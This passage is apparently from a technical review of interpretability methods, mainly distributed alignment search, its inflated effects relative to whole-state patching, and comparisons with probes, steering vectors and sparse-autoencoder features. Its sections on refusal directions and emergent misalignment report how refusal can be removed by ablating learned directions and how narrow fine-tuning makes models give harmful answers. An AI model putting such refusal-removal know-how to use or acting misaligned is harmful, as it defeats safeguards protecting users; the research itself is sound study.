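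Testing on new inputs guards against some other failures of DAS, but it doesn't remove the excess. On new templates for the two-name task, DAS exceeded T in all 13 models tested. A shift that is the same for every input carries over to new inputs as well as a real mechanism does. Often, the excess disappeared only when the test sentences had a different construction. On one such set of grammar tests, the median effect of DAS fell to 0.45T, so the direction also lost much of its genuine effect.

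Using more dimensions doesn't prevent this either. At ranks of 2 to 64, DAS exceeded T in nearly every case where it had done so with one direction. When the name task used twenty different names, the pairs no longer shared one gradient, so a single direction reached only 0.15T to 0.23T. With 16 dimensions, the effect rose to between 1.13T and 1.60T.

### Results inside the network

At earlier layers, G is the point of comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped six models of up to one billion parameters by training DAS at every second layer and in every region of the sentence. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input reaches, or about 90%. The median excess at these sites was 0.14T.

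Much of this excess effect works through attention. An attention head computes a score for each position and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, which determine how much the last token reads from each position. If a position has a weight of 1%, raising its score by 4.6 lifts the weight to 50%. The real difference between two inputs may barely change this score, but a trained direction can raise it a lot by combining part of that difference with whatever the head responds to.

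To measure this, the researchers repeated each intervention with every later attention weight frozen at its value from the unedited base run. Freezing removed 58% of DAS's excess, summed over all sites. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its summed effect, so freezing doesn't disable every intervention.

In the movie review, patching the verb's whole hidden state at layer 10 has an effect of about 0.1T, because by then the network has moved most of the sentiment elsewhere. DAS has an effect of 0.86T at the same site, but only 0.09T when attention is frozen, so almost all of its effect came from making later layers attend to the verb more than they normally would.

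#### Off-route sites

Some sites look inactive when researchers patch the whole state. Because some effects appear only when two parts of a sentence are patched together, Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each site together with one other region of the same layer and measured how much the site added to the effect. They call a site *off-route* if DAS has a significant effect there but whole-state patching does not, either alone or in the best pairing.

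Nearly a quarter of the sites (4,300) were off-route. Freezing attention removed 75% of the summed DAS effect at the off-route sites. Unlike Liu and Chen's planted pathways, these sites are in unmodified models and don't depend on an unusual choice of subspace.

There are many such sites, but most had effects too small to be mistaken for a discovery. The median effect was 0.04T, and nine in ten were below 0.43T. Still, a map of DAS effects alone would show all of these sites as places where the concept matters.

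In defense of DAS, two copies of the concept may cancel at such a site, as in the x − x + x reading of the three-unit network, and the measurements can't exclude this. But the later layers receive only the sum, and the upper bound on the whole state's effect at these sites had a median of 0.001T. Even if the site contains two copies, the unedited network passes almost none of that information to the output.

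### Changing the objective

If the objective causes the excess, a different objective might prevent it. Yuntai Bao, Xuhong Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose CDAS, a variant of DAS, because they are concerned that maximising the probability of an answer makes steering prone to overfitting. CDAS keeps the interchange intervention but trains the edited model to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next word. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Unlike cross-entropy, it therefore penalises an edit that makes the model more certain than it was on the source input.

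Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the three objectives. The table's last column gives the number of off-route sites among the 4,630 where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect.

| Objective for DAS | Effect at the last hidden state | Off-route sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64T to 3.00T (medians per model) | 4,300 |
| Squared error aimed at T | 3.0% away from T (overall median) | 4,354 |
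| CDAS | 0.91T to 1.06T (medians per model) | 3,720 |

CDAS removes most of the excess at the last hidden state, although its effect on individual tasks ranged from −0.15T to 1.95T. Inside the network it helps much less, and the squared-error loss with target T doesn't help at all. Both methods train the edit to reproduce the full effect of the source input at a site that may carry only a small part of it. If the site normally contributes 0.1T, an edit with an effect of 0.8T is still below the target, so training keeps increasing its effect.

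Using the site's own G as the squared-error target worked much better. Across all sites, the learned effect followed G with a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of zero. This is partly expected, since the edit was trained to match whole-state patching. The result does show that DAS has no inherent tendency to overshoot, but not that the learned direction is the right one.

Even an untrained direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole hidden state. Outside the name task, the difference of means had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and the mean gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect, as the geometry predicts. Training matters because an objective that rewards larger effects makes it favor such directions.

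### Published scores compared with whole-state patching

#### CausalGym's ranking

Arora and colleagues reported whole-state patching in an appendix, where they called it "vanilla" and described it as far more expressive than the one-dimensional methods. Even so, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. The other methods together did so in only 112 of 1,740 comparisons.

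The gap is most striking where the model can't do the task. Pythia-14M should continue "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "ever", and should prefer "never" if the sentence begins with "The". It got 38% of these sentences right, which is worse than guessing. Whole-state patching had a log odds-ratio of 0.10, which changes the odds by about 10%, so there was hardly any effect of the input for DAS to locate. Yet DAS scored 5.50, which multiplies the odds by about 245.

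Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs. The swap matters on the 19 of 29 tasks where the two sentences can differ in token count. They fixed the error and reran those tasks on five small Pythia models. The difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 of the whole-state score, and the probes reached 0.96–1.00. DAS remained far above both, at 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. So the published results understate how well the simpler methods perform, but the error doesn't explain why DAS scores higher.

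The ranking changes when the methods are scored by selectivity, which subtracts the effect on arbitrary labels. By the median ratio across tasks, DAS was more selective than whole-state patching in only the two smallest of the nine models.

Whole-state patching in Pythia-1B supports another of CausalGym's findings, giving the same path for the negation in sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". But the DAS map also showed a strong effect at the first word, "No" or "The", as late as layer 8. From layer 6 onwards, this effect was 1.1T to 1.4T, while the whole state's effect there was at most 0.06T. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect.

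#### The sentiment score of 109.8%

Tigges and colleagues trained their direction to maximise the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, an objective with no upper limit. On the same measure, a logistic regression probe scored 71.1% and the difference of means scored 73.9%.

Their code patched the direction at every token position of a layer, where patching the whole state gives exactly 100%. The extra 9.8 points can't come from a stronger signal in the whole state, but they may be noise. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on Pythia-1.4B, they got 114.7%, with a 95% band from 85.0% to 137.4%. Each model had only 22 to 28 test prompts, and the published figure comes from the best-scoring layer.

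In six of the seven models the band included 100%, and in the other it was entirely below 100%. The highest score was 198.8%, for Pythia-410M, but whether its band included 100% depended on a correction for the small sample. This well-known example is therefore weak evidence that scores exceed 100%, and the case that they do depends on the larger experiments.

#### Benchmarks that report accuracy

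Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't measure how far the odds shift, so it can miss cases where patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole hidden state. If patching the whole state moves the log odds from −2 to 2 and patching the learned direction moves them from −2 to 10, each counts as one success.

If whole-state patching fails on some pairs, the excess can instead appear as higher accuracy. At 8,800 of the 16,489 sites inside the network where DAS had the larger effect, its accuracy was also significantly higher. Median accuracy at these sites was 33% for DAS and 16% for whole-state patching. DAS can therefore have a higher IIA than whole-state patching for the same reason it has a larger log odds-ratio, so a higher IIA isn't by itself a sign of a better subspace.

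### A check to report with learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report three things with every learned effect:

1. The effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone or with one other region, whichever is larger on the training pairs.
2. The ratio of the learned effect to this reference. If it is reliably above 1, the excess belongs to the direction that the objective selected and isn't extra evidence about the site.
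3. Whether the reference itself is above zero. If it isn't, the learned effect is no evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned intervention with attention frozen. The whole check needs at most five edited runs per test pair and no gradients, and it works for a direction found by any method. The table shows the results for cross-entropy DAS in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects in units of T. The last row uses a different prompt, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

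| Site | DAS | Whole state | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Last hidden state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

DAS alone makes "cherished" at layer 10 seem more important than "sweet" at layer 8, but whole-state patching reverses the order. The last two rows are off-route, and the effect at "very" mostly remains after freezing, so such effects don't arise only through attention.

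The learned direction was patched alone, but the site may contribute more in combination with another region. A ratio below 1, as for "sweet" at layer 2, therefore isn't evidence against a direction.

### Limits of the comparison

The theory is only a first-order approximation. It describes the last hidden state well, except in Gemma-2-9B, which squashes its final scores to keep them below a fixed size. In that model, the largest effect exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none once the squashing step was removed. Inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The comparison of DAS with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, because both effects are measured by running the model.

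All fourteen models were base models, not further trained as assistants. The experiments inside the network covered only one-dimensional subspaces, and they tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on only three grammar tasks. The reference can also be too low, because it copies the state at the last token of each region and combines at most two regions. It therefore misses anything the network carries through three regions together.

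The check measures the size of an effect but can't identify the concept behind it. The suspect direction in the three-unit network has a ratio of exactly 1, so the check would not flag it. It would flag the residual direction in GPT-2, which has a ratio above 1 even though Makelov and colleagues consider it sound.

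## How learned directions compare with probes, class means and dictionary features

Researchers also compare a learned direction with those that other methods find without training on the model's output, because the size of an effect can't identify the concept behind the direction. If DAS, a probe and the difference of means all find the same direction, it seems less likely to be an artifact of DAS training. The strength of this evidence depends on how much agreement chance would produce and on what the methods have in common.

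### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of similarity between two unit directions p and q is their cosine, p·q, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For DAS, only the absolute value of the cosine matters, because replacing p with −p leaves the interchange intervention's edit, (p·δ)p, unchanged. The sign does matter for a *steering vector*, a fixed vector that researchers add to the hidden state.

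Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In d = 4,096 dimensions, their average absolute cosine is √(2/(πd)), or about 0.012. Searching for a match raises this chance level, to about 0.07 for the closest of 65,536 random features.

Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because real hidden states vary mostly along relatively few directions. Two random directions inside the same 60-dimensional subspace have an average absolute cosine of about 0.10. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.90 between directions from separately fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B. The empirical baseline was 0.11, ten times what random directions with the same number of dimensions would give.

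For subspaces, comparing the columns of P one by one is misleading, since rotating them leaves the edit unchanged. *Principal angles* avoid this. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. Their cosines are the singular values of P₁ᵀP₂, and for two k-dimensional subspaces the average squared cosine is

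overlap = (sum of the squared entries of P₁ᵀP₂) / k

Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1, and random ones have an overlap of k/d on average. In the four-neuron network, the rows for number and tense each have a cosine of only 0.71 with their rotated versions, but the original and rotated pairs span the same subspace, so their overlap is 1.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares a single direction v with a subspace using *coverage*, the share of v's squared length that lies inside the subspace. The chance level for a random direction is again k/d, which is tiny for a four-dimensional subspace but one half for a subspace with half of all the dimensions. A LoReFT edit needs two such comparisons, one with the span of R, which the edit writes to, and one with the span of W − R, which it reads from.

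Even an overlap far above chance may be weak evidence about a particular concept. Nadaf had an unmodified model process the same responses after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. The four main directions of the resulting difference had an average overlap of 0.513 between domains such as medicine and code, 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120. But the same procedure gave an even higher overlap, 0.801, for writing style. Comparing the two concepts directly was more informative, because the directions shared across domains for the speaker's character had an overlap of only 0.182 with those for style.

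### What a cosine can hide

Two vectors can have a low cosine similarity but the same effect. For example, if we take a steering vector v and add a disconnected direction that is perpendicular to v and three times as long, the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with v and an identical effect. The direction p learned by DAS can vary less in this way, because changing p also changes what the edit reads from the source input.

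Two directions can also have a high cosine even though the network uses them differently. In the three-unit network that copies x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), so the class means differ along (1, 0, 1)/√2. The suspect direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the output through a dormant unit, yet its cosine with the difference of means is 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 would be about forty times the chance level.

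Methods can also agree because they share a dataset in which two properties are correlated. For example, if its positive reviews are longer than its negative ones, a probe, the difference of means and DAS may all pick up length.

The cosine between two directions depends on the choice of inner product. If we multiply the second coordinate of the hidden state by ten and divide the weights that read it by ten, the later computation stays the same, but the cosine between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) falls from 0.6 to 0.07. Most studies still report ordinary cosines.

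### Sentiment directions in GPT-2

Tigges and colleagues compared five methods in the first layer of GPT-2 small, using the hidden states of adjectives in their movie review template. Two of the methods use no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means splits the states into two clusters and takes the line between their centres.

| Cosine with | DAS | Probe | Difference of means | PCA | K-means |
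|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Probe | 0.87 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Difference of means | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| PCA | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.88 |
| K-means | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1 |

The directions found by all the methods agree strongly, since two random directions in a model with 768 numbers per state typically have an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.03. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the directions found are noisy approximations of a single direction.

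The methods seem to differ systematically, though, rather than through independent noise. PCA is closer to k-means than the probe is, but farther from DAS. If the methods only had independent errors around one true direction, whichever of PCA and the probe was closer to k-means would also be closer to DAS. The probe and the difference of means are almost identical, and DAS is somewhat apart from the rest. Some distance is expected, since by the geometry in *Whose Effect Is It?*, the most effective direction at the last hidden state is about 40 degrees from the difference of means, a cosine of 0.77.

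The methods also use the same templated data, in which little varies except the sentiment words, so even a method without labels is likely to find sentiment. At the first layer, the direction may mainly reflect the words themselves.

Tests on other text are therefore better evidence than the cosines. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens from ordinary web text with the most extreme values along each direction and had GPT-4 label them as positive or negative. The DAS direction matched these labels 86% of the time, compared with 89% for the probe and 80% for the difference of means. In 96% of 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", the value along the DAS direction at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers. So the direction seems to track sentiment beyond the training adjectives, including how context changes a word's sentiment.

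Similar directions can still differ greatly in effect. In Pythia-1.4B, patching the DAS direction reversed the model's answer on 53.5% of pairs of human-written review phrases, while the difference of means did so on 17.4% and the probe on 16.8%. DAS may have found a direction closer to the one later layers use, but its training objective also rewarded larger effects. Two- and three-dimensional DAS subspaces generalised less well, reversing 49.0% and 39.4% of the answers.

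### Several directions for refusal

Earlier work had described refusal in chat models as depending on a single direction, the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead trained a direction by gradient descent so that adding it would cause refusals and removing it would stop them without changing answers to harmless requests. Across models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the trained direction controlled refusal about as well as the difference of means. Removing the trained direction also reduced accuracy on a benchmark of truthful answers by 40% less, on average, than removing the difference of means.

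They then required the trained direction to be perpendicular to the difference of means, and it still controlled refusal. They also found *cones* of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A cone here is the set of all combinations of perpendicular basis directions with non-negative coefficients. Most directions sampled from these cones controlled refusal, although performance fell as dimensions were added. Two training runs could therefore find directions whose cosine similarity is anywhere from 0 to 1. Two random directions from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine similarity of 0.70, so a researcher could easily mistake them for noisy estimates of one direction.

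Training required the two directions to have zero cosine similarity, so their orthogonality isn't evidence that they use different mechanisms. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore added a penalty for this influence and found several directions that barely affected one another. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, and removing four or more outperformed removing the difference of means. These results are reasonable evidence that refusal depends on more than one mechanism.

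The directions provide less independent evidence about refusal, because Wollschläger and colleagues generated the training targets by adding or removing the difference of means. Each direction was therefore trained to reproduce the behaviour that the difference of means produced. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. Their results support the claim that refusal has no unique direction, but any one of these directions could affect refusal under intervention even if the model rarely uses it otherwise.

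### Are steering vectors unique?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are generally not unique. A small edit v changes the scores of the possible next words by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the hidden state. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have approximately the same effect. The same holds for any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v under this approximation.

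The algebra is right, but the same n has to work on every input, and J varies across inputs. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later layer, so in practice the equivalence can only be approximate.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and sentiment. Adding random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to v had little effect on the trait scores that automatic classifiers gave the output. This is weak evidence if v is much longer than 1, because the added vector then barely changes v.

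A second test used perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the scores of all possible next words. Adding one of these vectors to v moved the scores 54 to 105% as far as v had moved them, so the edits with and without it were clearly not equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the scores even more, but it also moved the hidden state about √2 times as far, because a random vector is almost perpendicular to v. This difference in distance alone would make the change from adding a vector 0.71 times the change from replacing v. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. It was lower in Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68, so some directions may matter less there.

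Vectors from the difference of means and from PCA had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the trait scores of text steered with them differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions. The two vectors may steer the model in different ways, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the trait much, or if the classifier missed the change. A convincing test of equivalence would report each vector's effect relative to unsteered text, along with the difference between the two.

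These experiments therefore don't show how large the set of equivalent vectors is. The refusal results are better evidence that the direction isn't unique, because each direction there had a demonstrated effect.

### Directions left by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a direction responsible for this behavior by comparing a fine-tuned model's hidden states with those of the original model. According to Nadaf, directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from two others eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

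One of their measurements compares a trained edit with a difference of means. The edit was an adapter whose weight update had rank one, so it could write along only one direction. That direction had a cosine of 0.04 with the difference of means at the same layer, but by layer 40 the changes that the two caused had a cosine of 0.42. An edit can thus be nearly perpendicular to the class difference where it acts and still produce part of that difference in later layers, which a comparison at the edited layer alone would miss.

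The high cosines between datasets turned out to depend on the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with datasets in other formats, including some they had rewritten as code with the same content:

| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
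| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice, the same tastes as code | −0.12 |

The intervention results followed the same pattern. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

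Part of the original agreement therefore seems to come from the conversational format of the training data, though the models may still have something in common. Nadaf found that a subspace for reckless speakers, extracted before any fine-tuning, was shared by code and the other domains. Projecting it out of the hidden states throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace had no such effect. But removing the reckless-speaker subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the subspace may carry much more than a concept of misalignment.

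### Dictionary features as a comparison

Dictionary features are useful for checking a learned direction because a sparse autoencoder is trained without concept labels or the target output, so a match between the direction and one of its features can't come from a shared training objective. But a mismatch can occur because the dictionary is incomplete or because researchers have labelled its features badly.

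*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect a concept in new text and make a model write about it. It tested 500 concepts at each of four sites in Gemma 2 models. For each concept, an AI model wrote 72 training texts that expressed it and 72 that didn't. One of the methods was ReFT-r1, a trained relative of LoReFT that uses a single vector w for both tasks. It detects the concept from the product w·h, and steers the model by adding w in proportion to the strongest detections. LoReFT can read along one direction and write along another, so ReFT-r1 is a stricter test of whether a single direction can do both.

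ReFT-r1 was competitive on both tasks, and the difference of means was among the best at detection. Dictionary features did worse than either method on both tasks, which is more striking because Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the dictionary's own list of labels. But this doesn't show that the trained directions were closer to the model's own concepts, because ReFT-r1 and the difference of means learned from texts produced by much the same process as the detection tests, while the dictionary had to rely on automatic labels.

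The labels seem to have been part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the topic tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches among features likely to affect the output and tuned the steering strength for each. These features steered almost as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Selecting the best matches makes the dictionary look better, but it still contained useful directions that the earlier labels had not identified. A learned direction may therefore represent baseball even if it differs from the feature labelled "baseball". The dictionary may also have no feature for the concept, a limitation that Bao and colleagues mention.

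#### Why a dictionary can misdescribe a direction

Researchers sometimes feed a steering vector into a sparse autoencoder to see which features the vector contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two reasons why this goes wrong. They used a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, computed from 340 prompt pairs for Gemma 2 2B.

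The first reason is that a steering vector is a difference between hidden states, while the autoencoder was trained on whole hidden states. The encoder multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a bias and sets low values to zero. When the input vector is short, the bias mostly determines the result. The strongest feature for the corrigibility vector had a value of 95.0, and the same feature had a value of 89.1 for a vector of zeros. Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem, because the bias offsets components that are present in every hidden state, and subtraction has removed them from the steering vector.

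Second, a difference can contain negative amounts of a feature, which the encoder can't represent. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts. The encoder may set such a feature to zero and activate an unrelated one that points in nearly the opposite direction. In one case, the two features had a cosine similarity of −0.82, and the one that appeared in the decomposition was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

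Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the two hidden states separately and then subtracting the results. With DAS and LoReFT, a researcher can likewise pass the hidden state through the autoencoder before and after the edit and record which features change. This avoids treating a direction as a hidden state, although an edited state may still be unlike those the autoencoder was trained on.

#### What fine-tuning does to dictionary features

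*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* applies a similar comparison to whole models. It fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks and passed the hidden states from before and after fine-tuning through an autoencoder trained on the original model. After 2,000 examples of logical inference, the hidden states at layer 22 had an average cosine of 0.96 with the originals, but the cosine between their feature values was only 0.56. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.87.

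A cosine of 0.96 can understate how much a hidden state changed. It allows a perpendicular component 29% as long as the aligned one, and hidden states share large components that don't depend on the input, which keep their cosines high. The feature values may overstate the change, because a small movement can push a feature across its threshold and the autoencoder wasn't trained on states from the fine-tuned model.

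To identify what had changed, the study searched for the dictionary features with the highest cosine similarity to the main directions of the shift. With 1,152 numbers per hidden state and 262,144 features in the largest dictionary, the best match for a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.14, so a match near that level could be due to chance. The study also nudged the original hidden states along each direction and counted the features that switched on or off. Some of these features were unrelated to the task, which suggests that a fine-tuned direction usually mixes several features.

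LoReFT edits may be mixtures of the same kind, but none of these studies directly compares a LoReFT subspace with dictionary features. For a rank-4 edit in a model with d = 4,096 and a dictionary of 65,536 features, the feature that overlaps most with the span of R would have about 0.7% of its squared length inside that span by chance, equivalent to a cosine of 0.08. The span of W − R would need to be compared with the dictionary features in the same way.

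A low cosine similarity between a learned direction and a feature doesn't show which one is wrong. A probe may be tilted away from the concept to avoid a correlated one, a dictionary may have split the concept between features, or DAS may have added a component that only increases its effect. All the candidates must be tested on the same new inputs, with controls for side effects, before concluding that any of them is wrong.

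## Learned subspaces that passed independent tests

A subspace can do well on its training objective even if the model never uses it, so the best evidence for trained interventions comes from tests that the training didn't target. Some tests compare a learned direction with a circuit that researchers had already found by other means. Others apply a subspace to new prompts or new models, or check what else editing it changes.

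### The name-order direction in GPT-2

The most thoroughly checked example is the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8. Wang and colleagues had already identified, without DAS, which attention heads write the order of the two names at the last token and which heads read it. This made it possible to check the direction against both groups of heads.

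The name-copying heads read the hidden state and give each of the two names an attention score, which determines which name they copy. Makelov and colleagues used these heads to compute a second direction without any training. They took the gradient of the difference between the two scores with respect to the hidden state and averaged it over many sentences and three heads. This gives the direction along which a small change to the hidden state shifts attention most. The DAS direction had a cosine of 0.78 with this gradient, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, even though the DAS objective used only the model's final scores for the two names.

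The three heads together read 192 of the 768 dimensions. A random direction would have about half its length inside that subspace, while the DAS direction had 91%.

Patching along the gradient itself is a more demanding test because it can't use variation that the heads ignore. If the name order varied only along disconnected directions, the patch would have no effect. Instead, it lowered the logit difference by 111.5%, close to the 123.6% from patching the whole state. This is good evidence that the heads read the name order along the gradient on ordinary inputs.

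The case for the DAS direction is slightly weaker because the direction lies about 39 degrees from the gradient and had a larger effect than the whole state. Makelov and colleagues suggest that it also affects backup heads outside the three they studied, though the training objective may explain some of the difference.

To find which components write to the DAS direction, Makelov and colleagues measured the projection of every attention head's and MLP's output onto it on ordinary prompts. Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as writing the name order gave different values for the two orders. The disputed MLP direction fails this test because the MLP writes the signal only when patched.

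The result didn't depend much on the training setup. Training on a subset of the writing heads gave a similar direction. When trained on only two names and one template, DAS overfitted, scoring much higher on its training sentences than on new ones, but layer 8 still gave the strongest effect. A 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream reached an IIA of 89%, and 86% after the researchers separated the parts that one of the name-copying heads does and doesn't read.

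Together, these checks make a dormant pathway an unlikely explanation for most of the effect. They don't identify a unique direction, since the gradient and the DAS direction both work. They also require a circuit to compare against, which researchers don't have for most concepts in larger models.

### Recovering the circuit with DAS

In their reply, Wu and colleagues approached the same circuit from the other side. They trained a DAS direction for the name order at seven points in every layer and looked at where IIA was high:

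| Site at the last token | IIA |
|---|---|
| Input to layer 8 | 11% |
| Output of layer 8's attention | 48% |
| Output of layer 8 | 69% |
| Input and output of the MLP, any layer | about 0% |

The name order therefore enters the residual stream mainly through layer 8's attention, with a smaller contribution from layer 7, as Wang and colleagues had found. Intervening at layer 7 on all 16 tokens before the last one together gave an IIA of only 3%.

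No head in layer 8 had worked alone, so Wu and colleagues also trained on all the heads except one. IIA fell most when they left out head 6 or head 10, as the earlier analysis would predict. In layer 9, leaving out head 9, which Wang and colleagues had identified as copying names most strongly, caused the largest drop, both for receiving the name order and for fetching the right name. But head 9 alone also had an IIA of 0%, and approaching the whole layer's score took up to 11 heads.

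There were many candidate sites for DAS, and its scores were high roughly where they should have been according to an independent analysis. This agreement is evidence that DAS does not succeed everywhere researchers apply it.

In the attention heads' outputs before mixing, DAS found the correct name with an IIA of 13%, while whole-state patching scored 0%. Wu and colleagues count this as an alignment that the simpler method missed. But the training objective may have produced the higher score, as it may have at the off-route sites in *Whose Effect Is It?*

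### Price brackets in Alpaca

GPT-2's name task has a single template-like structure, so it is a weak test of whether a learned subspace would still work if the instructions changed. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They told the model to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca gets 85% of these right.

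They compared four causal models, each of which solves the task perfectly:

- *Left boundary*: one true-or-false variable records whether the price is above the lower bound.
- *Left and right boundary*: a second variable records whether the price is below the upper bound.
- *Mid-point distance*: a variable holds the middle of the bracket, and the answer depends on how far the price is from it.
- *Bracket identity*: a variable holds both bounds.

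Since all four give the same answers, only an intervention can tell them apart. Suppose the base bracket is 2.00 to 7.00 with a price of 1.00, and the source bracket is 3.00 to 6.00 with a price of 8.00. Both answers are "no". But the source price is above its lower bound, so copying the left-boundary variable from the source into the base should change the base answer to "yes", because 1.00 is below the base's upper bound of 7.00.

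The table compares the highest IIA that Boundless DAS reached at any layer and token with the score of a random rotation.

| Causal model | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | 86% | about 50% |
| Mid-point distance | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | 72% | about 60% |

Boundless DAS trains a rotation with 16.8 million numbers, yet it couldn't make the last two causal models fit well. This is evidence that the method can't fit every algorithm one proposes. But the comparison is slightly uneven, because the boundary variables take only two values while a mid-point can take hundreds. A trained edit can therefore fit the boundaries more easily, whether or not Alpaca uses them.

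#### Changing the prompt

The transfer tests kept the learned subspaces fixed and changed the prompts:

| Test | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Training bracket, 5.49 to 8.49 | 94% | 94% |
| New bracket, 2.51 to 5.51 | 95% | 95% |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | 84% | 83% |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 83% |

The scores for the new bracket show that the subspace hadn't memorised particular prices. Changing the answer words is an even better test, because a direction that only made "yes" more likely should fail it. However, IIA dropped in the last few layers at the final token, where the model has presumably begun to turn its decision into a particular word.

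For contrast, Wu and colleagues trained Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights. IIA reached up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. They also found a subspace that made this network favour "dog" and "give". But IIA fell to 0% on every transfer test, and when they moved the subspace to another network with different random weights.

The Alpaca result therefore depends on something the model learned that works across brackets and answer words, but this could still be a pathway Alpaca doesn't normally use. An edit along a dormant direction might push the model towards "above the lower bound" for every bracket. Grant and colleagues later found that Boundless DAS edits in this model produce hidden states unlike its natural ones, which gives this possibility some empirical support.

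### One direction in several related models

A learned direction can also be tested by moving it into a model with different weights. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) did this in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, with a direction for whether a model answers from its prompt or its memory. A typical prompt contains the statement that the capital of France is London, followed by a question about the capital of France. The correct answer is "London" if an added instruction is to follow the context, and "Paris" if the instruction is to ignore it.

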